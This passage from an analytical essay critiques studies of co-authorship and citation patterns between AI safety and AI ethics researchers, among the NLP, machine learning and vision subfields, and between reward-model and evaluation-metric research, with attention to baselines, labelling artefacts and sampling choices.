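Correcting for chance also changes how the result compares with other fields. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc compares the 83.1% with a study of Brazilian science in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within one discipline, but warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Random pairing would produce far fewer in-group links among many disciplines than between two groups. If there were ten disciplines of equal size, the expected share would be 10%, and 64.8% would correspond to an assortativity of 0.61, close to the figure for safety and ethics.

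### How the labels affect the result

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That description cannot be right, because excluding the mixed authors, whose papers match keywords from both lists, would raise the share to 100%.

They apparently assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics instead. All ten sets of in-group shares in the paper fit that reading to within rounding, including those calculated after removing the most connected authors or papers. The proceedings version by Roytburg and Miller links to their code and filtered data, which should show how they assigned mixed authors.

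The most natural rule, assigning mixed authors to the side where they have more keyword matches, would create some homophily automatically, because each author's label would come from the same papers that create the author's links. For example, if everyone writes three papers, with different co-authors each time, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, then topic has no influence on who works with whom. But if authors are labelled by the majority of their papers, two people who wrote a safety paper together will get the same label 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if labels were independent of co-authorship. This is because each of them is labelled ethics only if their other two papers are both about ethics, which has a one-in-four chance.

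Both null models would give about 50% in this example, so the extra 12.5 points would look like a preference for one's own group. The effect gets weaker as people write more papers. With five papers each, co-authors would be on the same side 57% of the time. How much of the real 83.1% arises this way is unknown, but many authors in the network probably have only two or three papers in the data.

The paper network avoids this problem because each paper's label comes from its own words and its links come from its authors. But it measures something slightly different. It links two papers if at least one person wrote both, so the 71.2% largely reflects whether researchers stick to one subject. They do so more than chance would predict, but 29% of the links still join a safety paper to an ethics paper. Prolific authors strongly influence these percentages, since someone with ten papers creates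 45 links, compared with one link for someone with two papers. Professors who sign many of their students' papers may also appear more versatile than the people doing the daily work.

Roytburg and Miller argue that the two networks differ because a few interdisciplinary authors connect the literature while the researchers themselves remain segregated. That may be partly true. But the author network would also look more segregated than the paper network if the labelling inflated its in-group share, so the gap alone is not evidence that there are few such authors.

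### Do a few authors hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller rank authors by their number of co-authors and find that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics pass through the top 1% of authors, and 88.1% through the top 5%. They conclude that communication between the fields is "critically dependent on a few central individuals". The table shows the corresponding shares in their two null models and the results of removing the most connected authors.

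| Authors removed | Group | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| 0 | Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | Top 1% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| 50 | Top 5% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | Top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 200 | Top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

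With shuffled labels, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths, so about nine-tenths of the concentration does not depend on the boundary between the fields. The remaining 5.1 points are statistically significant but small. For the top 5%, the difference is only 1.7 points.

The gap between the real network and the rewired one is much larger, at 19.7 points for the top 1%. But rewiring breaks up clusters of every kind, so the gap could just as well come from clustering by laboratory, university or country.

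The most dramatic number in the table is the fall to zero after the removal of 100 authors. Roytburg and Miller take it as a sign of "extreme fragility". But 1% of 4,564 is about 46 people, and by then they had removed all of them, and people who are no longer in the network cannot carry any paths. If the ten busiest airports in the world closed, the share of passengers changing planes there would also be zero, even if everyone could still get home by another route. The share falls to zero in both null models for the same reason. (The 13.2% left after 50 removals is puzzling, since that should already have removed all 46. Either the group was larger than 1% of the network or the two rankings were slightly different.)

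Roytburg and Miller also write that connectivity drops far faster than in the null models, but the shares they report do not support this. Over 200 removals, the top 5%'s share falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links. These are shares of the paths that still exist, so they cannot show how many paths disappeared. A test of fragility would count how many pairs of safety and ethics authors could no longer reach each other after the removals, and compare that with the loss among pairs within each field. The paper does not report this count.

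The paper reports that removing the 400 most connected authors, about 9% of the network, raises the in-group share from 83.1% to 90.7%. This corresponds to a rise in assortativity from 0.66 to 0.81. It is better evidence that highly connected authors account for a disproportionate number of the links between the fields, though the labelling may again explain some of the rise. Highly connected authors tend to have many papers and the remaining authors few, so the remaining authors' labels depend more heavily on the papers they share.

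Removing the most connected papers from the paper network raises safety's in-group share from 46.5% to 62.0% and lowers that of ethics from 61.6% to 56.7%. Roytburg and Miller infer that safety research gets its diversity from a few hub papers. Many of these hubs appear to have been ethics papers, since removing an ethics paper removes links within ethics and between the fields, but none within safety.

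Cross-group paths remain after 100 authors are removed, and the rest of the top 5% still carry 81.8% of them. bradleclerc overstates the results by writing that connectivity between the communities drops to zero without the top 1% of bridge authors. The study's abstract also misreports them, attributing more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers when the results are for authors.

Another version of the claim is that only 1% of authors bridge the divide. A page on a personal fact-checking site, *R0058/2026-04-03/C001* (2026), correctly points out that the study chose this 1% in advance and then measured how many paths run through the group. The other 99% may also connect the fields. The page concludes that the study doesn't give the percentage of authors who connect them, and suggests the 9.5% of papers with mixed keywords as a rough substitute. The study's count of mixed authors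 would be a closer substitute, but it is probably too high because a single stray keyword can put someone in that category. Nobody has counted the authors who do substantial work in both fields.

### How far apart the authors are

Roytburg and Miller also report what percentage of pairs can reach each other through shared co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
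|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three co-authorship steps, cross-group pairs are the least connected, as would be expected if the two fields were divided. Within five steps, however, ethics authors can reach a larger proportion of safety authors than of other ethics authors. The ethics side is therefore rather scattered, not a close-knit community set apart from safety, and ethics researchers are often as hard to link to each other as to safety researchers.

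Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-group figure with the average of the two within-group figures. The cross-group figure is 1.4 percentage points lower at three steps and 2.4 lower at five. At seven steps the gap is 1.0 points and no longer statistically significant. When they weight each link by the number of joint papers, cross-group paths tend to be somewhat longer, though they describe the average path lengths as "superficially similar". This suggests a modest separation, visible mostly over short distances in the network.

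They put more weight on another comparison, in which 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect within five steps, against 21.5% after the labels are shuffled. This gap looks larger, but the 21.5% is suspiciously high. Shuffled labels should give the average for all pairs in the network. Judging by the figures in the table, that average would be about 18% if every author belonged to one of two sides of about equal size. It would reach 21.5% only if more than four-fifths of the authors were on the safety side, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly even division of links.

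One possible explanation is that the table covers only authors with "pure" labels, while the shuffle also assigns those labels to mixed authors. Mixed authors tend to have more papers and therefore more connections, so including them would raise the percentage. If so, the 4.6-point gap would partly reflect how well connected mixed authors are, and the 2.4-point shortfall would better measure the divide. The study would also have treated mixed authors differently in different calculations.

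Most pairs of researchers in the network are far apart. Even among safety researchers, 60% of pairs are not connected within seven co-authorship links. Many researchers in the same field, whether safety or ethics, therefore presumably learn about each other's work by reading it rather than through co-authors.

### Co-authorship mistaken for citation

The study contains no citation data, but some later work treats it as evidence about citations. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), an ICML paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", describes it as an investigation of "citation patterns" that found "citation homophily" in both communities.

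The mistake does little damage to Jha and colleagues' argument. They want major conferences to use separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, and they cite the study to show that researchers cluster socially, for which co-authorship is reasonable evidence. But anyone who relied on their description would conclude that safety and ethics researchers ignore each other's papers, which the study didn't test.

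Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship because, they argue, writing a paper together shows full engagement with someone else's research agenda, while a citation is a noisy sign of influence and its direction complicates the analysis. They also point out that AI research is highly collaborative, with 3.2 authors for every paper in their data, so there are plenty of links to study. They list as a limitation that their findings measure social and institutional separation and do not necessarily show a lack of intellectual exchange. Some of the paper's language goes further, such as when it describes removing busy authors as a test of "intellectual exchange" between the fields.

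### A network of well-known safety papers

A smaller study, *What holds AI safety together?*, examines what connects the universities, companies and non-profit organisations in AI safety. Anna Thieser and a fellow social science PhD student at Columbia University collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The two students posted their first results on LessWrong and asked readers to point out errors and omissions.

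In this network, over 95% of authors belong to a single connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them. The same is true of 95.6% of institutions. Academic and company authors form distinct clusters, but the assortativity coefficient for institutions is only 0.087, close to random mixing. (The post does not specify which trait this coefficient is based on, but the context suggests the type of institution.) The students compare the field to a "trading zone", in which different kinds of organisation exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent.

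The 0.087 for universities and companies is compatible with the 0.66 for safety and ethics, because universities and companies could work together constantly within AI safety while hardly anyone in either worked with an ethics researcher. The 0.087 is also weaker evidence of openness than it looks, since assortativity tends to fall when one group is small, and only a few of the 363 institutions are large companies. The students' other results suggest that these companies are fairly closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institutions, but they rank well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners are themselves well connected.

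Authors who connect the network often have more than one employer. Fewer than 10% of authors have several affiliations across the papers, but they make up over 60% of authors in the upper range of betweenness, the measure of how many shortest paths run through a person. Most of them moved between academia and industry in mid-career, while a minority were students who took a job after their doctorate. These moves plausibly explain how ideas and contacts travel between sectors. Roytburg and Miller do not describe bridge authors this concretely.

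Part of this pattern would appear even if changing jobs had no effect on anyone's connections, because high betweenness and having different affiliations on different papers both require at least two papers in the collection. An author with only one paper cannot lie on a shortest path between other people, since that paper already links all of the author's co-authors directly to each other. Comparing only authors with two or more papers would show whether job changes matter.

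The larger problem is how the students chose the papers. They began with landmark papers and added others found through social media, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and searches for prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They said they wanted to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. But searching for more papers by prominent researchers adds links to people already in the network, which makes it more connected. Famous papers also tend to have many authors. This collection has about nine different authors per paper, compared with 3.2 in the conference data.

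This helps to explain why the two studies give such different impressions of AI safety. Nearly everyone in the hand-picked network is connected, while most pairs of safety authors in the conference network are more than seven steps apart. The canon has a well-connected core, but that is weak evidence about the thousands of less famous researchers who publish at conferences.

Readers of the post raised related objections. One listed fellowship programmes that pair newcomers with experienced mentors, such as MATS, which alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Including these programmes' papers would bring the collection to perhaps 400 or 500. The reader suggested that the programmes might explain why universities appear so central, because they borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this could distort the results and said they planned to repeat the analysis with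 a larger, less selective collection. They had considered choosing papers by fixed criteria from the start, but worried that keywords would misrepresent such a fragmented field.

The students had also considered using citations. Thieser told one reader that it would be hard to adjust citation counts convincingly for a paper's age in a field that moves quickly and publishes many posts and preprints. A citation is also more ambiguous than a joint paper, and the students were more interested in collaboration than influence. She accepted that citations would capture a different and much larger population. As the reader had pointed out, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, 25 times the number of papers in the whole collection.

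## Citation evidence: how often AI subfields cite one another

Searches of arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, found no count of citations between AI safety and AI ethics papers, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest substitute is an analysis of how often papers in each field mention the other. Researchers have counted citations among three larger communities, NLP, machine learning and computer vision, and each cites its own papers about twice as often as chance would predict. The three are not equally closed, however, and computer vision cites machine learning slightly more often than chance.

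### How often safety and ethics papers mention each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They used GPT-6 Luna, a language model, to check whether each paper refers to the other field at all.

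According to the model, 75% of AI ethics papers and 60% of AI safety papers never mention the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing. The model also scored every paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Over 95% of papers scored below 3 on both scales.

The remaining 163 papers differed by field. About 1.5% of ethics papers confronted safety directly, for example by arguing that talk of future catastrophe obscures present harms, while 0.3% of safety papers confronted ethics. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them in depth (2.7%, against 1.4% of ethics papers doing the reverse), and more often built a real connection between the fields (2.1% against 1.2%).

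Human values are the most common point of contact between the fields. Methods for learning what people want, such as reward modelling, appear in about a quarter of the papers that connect the fields and over a third of those that confront the other side, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Technical robustness appears in a fifth of the disengaged papers but in none of the 59 connecting papers or the 32 confrontational ones. This makes sense if researchers look to the other field when deciding what a system should do, but not when trying to make it resist attacks.

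None of this is a citation count, so a paper that mentions AI ethics once in its introduction counts the same as one that cites thirty ethics papers. A safety paper might also use a technique from fairness research without naming the field, and it is unclear how the model would treat that.

The model's judgements are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent test. The check they describe did not cover the yes-or-no question behind the 75% and 60%.

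### What a direct count would need

A citation study would first need a list of safety and ethics papers, labelled without using their citations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats harm to Black communities, is a possible starting point. It uses language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and identifies 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

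Labeling papers by conference would be misleading, because about 66% of the ethics papers in the corpus appeared at general machine learning and NLP conferences rather than specialist ethics ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figure of 75% covers only the specialist conferences, where researchers may have less contact with safety research than those who present fairness work at NeurIPS.

The definition of safety would also affect the result. Silva uses a narrow one, which covers highly capable systems and excludes the general reliability work that Roytburg and Miller included. Even so, interpretability makes up 35% of the safety papers. If interpretability researchers mostly cite each other, safety could look like a silo because of one large topic. Only 28 of the papers are about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. A citation count based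 on this corpus would therefore provide very little evidence about whether ethics researchers read work on catastrophic risk, which is what most of the public argument is about.

The baseline would have to change from year to year, because safety has grown so quickly. In 2020 the corpus has 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers, so safety was about 10% of the two fields' output. By 2025 it has 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers, and safety's share is 51%. An ethics paper that cited five papers from the two fields at random would miss safety 60% of the time with the 2020 mix, but only 3% of the time with the 2025 mix. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers go back to 2018, so many of them had hardly any safety research to mention. This could also explain why safety papers mention ethics more often than the reverse.

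Citation rates are also hard to measure because well over half of the safety papers in the corpus date from 2025, and few people have had time to cite them. Researchers would have to either wait a year or two, or count only citations made soon after publication.

A study of citations between AI safety and ethics would need reference lists that include preprints, company reports and forum posts, since much safety research appears only in those forms. It would also need to test whether safety and ethics papers cite each other less than papers on other pairs of equally close topics do, because papers on specialised topics usually cite work on the same topic. If safety papers cited ethics papers at 0.3 times the chance rate, that would mean little if papers on robot control cited papers on machine translation at the same rate.

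### NLP, machine learning and vision

Muntakim and colleagues created SciTraj, a network of 573,126 links among 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. Each link shows how two papers are related, for example that one extends the other's method or overcomes a limitation reported in the other. Between 2022 and 2024, papers in NLP, machine learning and vision were linked to papers in their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected from a uniform draw.

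However, software creates these links, and linked papers need not cite each other. For two of the six types of relationship, the software connects papers whose abstracts are very similar and whose publication dates are a suitable distance apart. For the other four, it finds a sentence in a paper that states a relevant claim, such as a limitation of the work, checks that the surrounding text supports it, and connects the paper to others with related content.

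This method favours links within a community. People who attend the same conferences tend to describe their work in the same terms, so their abstracts look alike. If a vision researcher borrowed a technique from NLP but described it in vision terms, the software might well miss the connection.

Muntakim and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with 138,049 real citations. The table gives both sets of ratios for 2022–2024. The last column and the two ratios for NLP citing machine learning are derived from the other ratios and each community's share of the papers.

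| Link | Ratio, similarity links | Ratio, real citations | Share of the citing community's real citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP to NLP | 2.07 | 1.99 | 82% |
| NLP to machine learning | 0.40 | 0.56 | 16% |
| NLP to vision | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Machine learning to NLP | 0.19 | 0.38 | 16% |
| Machine learning to machine learning | 2.71 | 2.26 | 65% |
| Machine learning to vision | 0.48 | 0.65 | 19% |
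| Vision to NLP | 0.07 | 0.11 | 5% |
| Vision to machine learning | 0.86 | 1.12 | 32% |
| Vision to vision | 2.41 | 2.12 | 64% |

Real citations show the same general pattern as the similarity links, but the communities look less closed. All three in-group ratios are lower for real citations, and five of the six cross-community ratios are higher, by 30% to 100%. The exception is the ratio for NLP citing vision, which falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The paper concludes that all six cross-community ratios are below chance. That is true of the similarity links but not of the real citations, where vision cites machine learning at 1.12 times the chance rate.

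NLP is the most closed of the three subfields, even though it has the lowest in-group ratio. It has the most papers, which limits how high its ratio can go. The maximum ratio, which a subfield would reach if it cited only itself, is 2.4 for NLP, 3.5 for machine learning and 3.3 for vision. As a fraction of the largest possible excess over chance, NLP scores 0.70, machine learning 0.51 and vision 0.48. The last column also shows NLP as the most closed, with 82% of its citations going to its own papers, compared with about 65% for each of the others.

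NLP and vision have the weakest connection by far. Adjusted for the number of papers available in each field, NLP authors cite other NLP papers roughly 30 times as often as they cite vision papers. This alone does not make NLP a silo, since a researcher who studies translation has little use for most work on detecting pedestrians.

The result for machine learning rests on one conference, NeurIPS. The collection doesn't include papers from ICML and ICLR, so citations to them aren't counted. NeurIPS also publishes many papers about images, and a vision paper's citation to one of these counts as a citation between communities, so the figure of 1.12 probably overstates how much vision researchers read outside their own subject.

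### A longer comparison of subfields

Li and colleagues cover a longer period, from 2000 to 2024, and 106,622 papers from 13 conferences. They divide the field into vision, machine learning, NLP, web and information retrieval, and a general "AI" category of papers from AAAI and IJCAI. Over the whole period, vision papers cited other vision papers 5.3 times as often as expected by chance. The same ratio was 4.6 for NLP and 4.4 for web and information retrieval. Between subfields, only citations from vision to machine learning exceeded the chance rate, at 1.1 times. Machine learning papers cited each of the other subfields at no more than 0.3 times the chance rate.

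These in-group ratios are more than twice those from SciTraj, but much of the difference arises because a field's share of the papers limits how high its ratio can go. NLP makes up 41% of the papers in SciTraj but only 7% here, so even under the same baseline, its maximum possible ratio would be 2.4 in SciTraj and 14.6 here.

Vision's ratio of 5.3 is higher than a uniform draw would allow. Vision supplies 27% of the papers, so under that baseline the ratio could not exceed 3.7, even if vision papers cited only each other. The formula that Li and colleagues print allows a ratio of 5.3 because it ignores how many citations each subfield makes. If they used that formula, vision papers must make at least 1.4 times as many citations within the data as the average paper, and part of vision's apparent insularity would come from its longer reference lists.

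The same problem affects the trend over time. Most in-group ratios fell over the 25 years, but vision's rose from 4.1 to 6.2. Li and colleagues suggest that vision researchers developed a standard way of doing research and now find most of the relevant literature in their own conferences.

Longer reference lists may also explain the rise in vision's ratio for citing itself, since they would raise all of vision's ratios together. Dividing that ratio by vision's ratio for citing machine learning, which rose from 0.8 to 1.3, removes this effect and gives about 5.1 at the start and 4.8 at the end. Paper for paper, vision researchers cited vision about five times as often as machine learning in both periods. Their preference for vision over machine learning did not grow, though their preference for vision over the other subfields may have.

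NLP became more open to machine learning. Its ratio for citing machine learning rose from 0.6 to 1.1, while in-group ratios fell in most subfields. In the general AI category, the in-group ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4, so AAAI and IJCAI papers now cite other AAAI and IJCAI papers less often than chance would predict. This drop probably has more to do with the category than with any change in the researchers. Four of the category's five most cited papers are about images. Similar papers at AAAI would naturally cite the main vision conferences, and those citations count as going to another subfield.

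The machine learning category has the same weakness. One of its five most cited papers, with 5,611 citations in the data, is the NeurIPS paper on Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in images. Those citations could make vision look considerably more dependent on machine learning than it is.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies use different baselines, but dividing one of a subfield's ratios by another cancels out that difference and makes the results easier to compare. For vision, Li and colleagues' data give a preference of about 5 to 1 for vision papers over machine learning papers, while the real citations in SciTraj give 2.12 / 1.12, or about 2 to 1. The remaining gap must come from the data.

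The choice of conferences probably accounts for some of the difference. Li and colleagues include only the three leading vision conferences, whose papers are heavily cited. Muntakim and colleagues leave out one of these, ECCV, and add two smaller conferences, WACV and ACCV. If papers there are cited less, adding them lowers the average number of citations a vision paper receives from other vision papers. For machine learning, SciTraj uses only NeurIPS, while Li and colleagues also include ICML and ICLR. If vision researchers cite NeurIPS more than the other two, SciTraj will make them look more open to machine learning.

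The databases may also matter. SciTraj uses Semantic Scholar, while Li and colleagues use OpenAlex, which sometimes treats the preprint and the conference version of a paper as separate works. A citation to the preprint then doesn't count towards the conference paper. If this happens more often for machine learning than for vision, Li and colleagues' results would make vision look more closed than it is.

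The periods also differ, but this seems less important for vision, whose relative preference hardly changed in Li and colleagues' data. It matters more for NLP, because a ratio covering 2000 to 2024 combines years when NLP cited machine learning much less often than chance would predict with years when it did so slightly more often.

The studies conflict on how often NLP papers have recently cited machine learning. SciTraj puts the rate at 0.56 times chance in 2022–2024, while Li and colleagues put it at 1.1 times chance for their latest period. The difference could come from the number of citations that NLP papers make, which affects the second figure but not the first. Nobody can tell from the published ratios which study is more accurate.

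Both studies find that vision papers cite machine learning more than machine learning papers cite vision. This suggests that ideas and tools flow mainly from the field that develops general methods to one that applies them. Li and colleagues find that about 30% of machine learning's citations to outside disciplines are to statistical ones, so the field may draw its methods more from mathematics than from neighbouring parts of AI.

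### NLP and the fields outside computing

An AI community might exchange ideas freely with other areas of computing while losing touch with other disciplines. Wahle and colleagues examined this for NLP and found that, of 3.1 million citations made by NLP papers, 81.8% went to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics, 2.6% to psychology and 1.0% to sociology.

The share of NLP's citations that went to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. NLP's score on the paper's index of citation diversity, the CFDI, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value. Most other fields did not show a similar decline.

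The falling index and the rising share are largely the same finding. When 83% of citations go to one field, the index cannot exceed 0.31, no matter how evenly the rest are divided.

Linguistics received 60% of NLP's citations to fields outside computing in 2000 and 27% in 2020. Mathematics gained most of what linguistics lost, presumably because neural networks require a lot of mathematics and little knowledge of grammar. NLP still cites linguistics more than most fields do, by 6.3 percentage points, a small margin for a field that studies language. The share of its citations that go to computer science is 73.9 points above the average for all fields, compared with 32.6 points for computer science as a whole.

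Much of the 81.8% must be NLP papers citing other NLP papers, because NLP is not one of the 23 fields in the data and the classifier presumably files most of it under computer science. The figure therefore combines citations within NLP with citations from NLP to the rest of computing. Wahle and colleagues also measured citations within NLP separately and found that NLP papers increasingly cite other NLP papers.

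The classifier could also have exaggerated the trend. An NLP paper from 1985 might describe a theory of syntax, and one from 2020 might describe a neural network for the same problem. If the classifier labels the first as linguistics and the second as computer science, NLP's citations to its own literature would appear to shift from linguistics to computer science, even if NLP researchers had never read much by linguists outside their community. This could explain some of the change, but probably not all of it.

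Li and colleagues provide a more recent measurement, up to 2024, and it shows no such decline. They calculated the diversity of disciplines in each paper's references and found that it stayed roughly the same from 2000 onwards in all five subfields, including NLP. (Their abstract nevertheless says that reliance on outside disciplines has grown.)

Both results can be right, because one describes individual papers and the other describes the whole field. Suppose half of all NLP papers cited only linguistics and the other half only computer science. The field's combined citations would be as diverse as two disciplines allow, but each paper's diversity would be zero. If the linguistics half then disappeared, the field's diversity would fall to zero and the average for individual papers would not change. NLP may have changed in a milder way, as papers that drew on linguistics became a smaller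 part of the field.

Li and colleagues also use narrower categories, such as signal processing and information systems, so a paper that cited several branches of computing instead of linguistics could still count as just as diverse. Some of these categories look unreliable. They place over 40% of the knowledge that vision draws on in engineering disciplines, including aerospace engineering, which seems unlikely. Wahle and colleagues' broad fields are the better guide to whether NLP has drifted away from linguistics and the social sciences, but their data end in 2022.

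### Papers funded by technology companies

A community can also form around a shared source of funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences to test whether research funded by large technology companies mostly cites other research with the same kind of funding. It identifies funders from the papers' acknowledgements. Industry-funded papers made up 10% of the total between 2018 and 2022, peaking at 11% in 2020.

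Industry-funded papers cite one another 2% more often than "other funding types", a much weaker result than the abstract suggests when it describes industry-funded research as "citing predominantly other industry-funded papers". If the 2% means two percentage points, as it would on the ORCP scale, and about 10% of available papers are industry-funded, the observed-to-expected ratio would be around 1.2. If it is a relative increase, the ratio would be about 1.02. Either way, funding divides AI research far less than subject does, since the in-group ratios for NLP, machine learning and vision are around 2 or higher.

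Even this small preference may instead reflect the age of the cited work. Gnewuch and Ruas also find that industry-funded papers cite newer work. Less than 2% of papers had industry funding before 2015, so researchers who favour recent literature will cite more industry-funded papers even if they ignore funding. A fair test would compare papers that cite work of the same age.

Differences in subject are a less likely explanation for why industry-funded papers cite each other, because these papers are not concentrated in one inward-looking subfield. NLP accounts for 31% of them and vision for 27%, which is close to each subfield's share of all the papers from these conferences.

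The acknowledgements also miss much company research, because engineers at a company's own laboratory may not thank their employer for funding, and their papers then count as unfunded. Gnewuch and Ruas chose acknowledgements because these identify direct funding more precisely than authors' affiliations do, and they treat the resulting numbers as a lower bound. But if much of the comparison group is company research, the measured difference between the groups will be too small, and the true preference could be stronger than 2%. The version of the Scopus database they used also leaves out NeurIPS.

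## Citation counts and benchmark tests: reward models and evaluation metrics

In the position paper *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Bloomberg researcher Sebastian Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do nearly the same job, yet the people who study them mostly ignore each other. He counts the citations between the two fields. Two fields may seldom cite each other and still miss nothing useful, so he also runs experiments to test whether the gap is harmful. The citation gap is probably real, though his keyword method makes its size uncertain. The experiments are weaker evidence, partly because they mostly compare metrics with general-purpose language models rather than purpose-built reward models.

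### Two ways to use a score

An evaluation metric scores a system's outputs to measure how good the system is. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. Many newer metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings.

A reward model helps train another model by scoring its outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used one to build InstructGPT. People first wrote example answers for a language model to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the reward model scored new answers from the language model, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

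*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already applied the same procedure to summaries. Its reward model predicts the log odds that people will judge one summary better than another, which amounts to:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.

Developers also prompt general-purpose language models to score outputs, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". They use the scores to evaluate and train systems, so the practice belongs to both fields.

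### How the fields parted

In Gehrmann's history, evaluation metrics were the first reward models for text. Around 2016, language generators learned by predicting the next word of a human text from the correct preceding words. In use, however, they had to continue from their own words, including any mistakes, and researchers judged them by metrics not used in training. Reinforcement learning let researchers train on the metric directly. The system generated a whole sentence, BLEU or a similar metric scored it, and training reinforced whatever scored well. Researchers tried this for translation, image captions and summaries.

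From about 2018, some researchers replaced word-overlap metrics with ones that compare meaning. New metrics could then move easily from evaluation to training. BLEURT, for example, appeared in 2020, was tested in an annual comparison of translation metrics, and was used as a reward in a 2021 experiment.

Modern reward models have a different origin. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. Researchers applied this approach to summarisation in 2019 and used it to train InstructGPT in 2022.

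The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, cites earlier work that used feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation, so Gehrmann's claim that it has "no references to the generation RL literature" is too strong. One of the cited papers, by Bahdanau and colleagues, appears to be the one Gehrmann uses as an example of the older tradition, and Ryan Lowe co-wrote both that paper and the InstructGPT one. Still, these citations take up a single sentence, and the method comes from the line of work that began with games and robots.

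### The citation count

Gehrmann searched the Semantic Scholar database for up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. This gave him about 10,000 citations a year for each field. He assigned each citation to a field by looking for signal words in the title or abstract of the cited paper:

| Field | Signal words |
|---|---|
| Evaluation metrics | metric, metrics |
| Reward models | reward, reinforcement, policy |
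| LLM-as-a-judge | judge |

Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between fields. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to papers with reward-model words, while 15–20% of those in metrics papers went to papers with metric words. Limiting the analysis to the top 100 or 200 papers showed similar trends. The search found only 76 LLM-as-a-judge papers, too few for firm conclusions.

Using signal words to classify papers can undercount or overcount citations between the two fields. The abstract of the 2022 paper on CometKiwi, the metric used in Gehrmann's translation experiment, does not contain the word "metric", so a reward-model paper that cited it would not count as citing the metrics field. The abstract of *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025) mentions "12 metrics", so a citation to it from another reward-model paper would wrongly count as a citation between fields.

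The list of signal words for reward models is much broader than the one for metrics. "Policy" and "reinforcement" also appear in papers on robot control and games, so the 40% figure partly measures how often reward-model papers cite reinforcement learning in general. Gehrmann chose broad terms to catch papers written before "reward model" became the usual name, and accepted that this could inflate the count. He left out "evaluation" as a signal word for metrics because almost every paper evaluates something. He advises caution about the exact percentages.

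None of these percentages has a baseline for chance, and 40% and 10% are not directly comparable because the word lists differ in breadth. Comparing how often each field cites papers that match the same list removes that difference. If the 10% limit holds in each direction, reward-model papers cite papers with reward-model words at least about four times as often as metrics papers do, and metrics papers cite papers with metric words at least one and a half times as often as reward-model papers do. Both fields therefore seem to favour their own work.

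It is less clear that the fields are citation silos, because much of the work they don't cite may be irrelevant to them. The metrics papers cite machine learning, NLP and vision venues about equally, so many of them presumably have little to do with text. Someone training a chatbot doesn't need a metric for medical scans, for example.

Age may also explain part of the gap. In 2025, reward-model research cited papers that were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for metrics research. Gehrmann treats this as further evidence that reward-model researchers overlook work from before large language models. But a young field has few old papers of its own, and, as with industry-funded papers, a preference for recent work can look like a preference for one's own field.

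### Choosing the better translation

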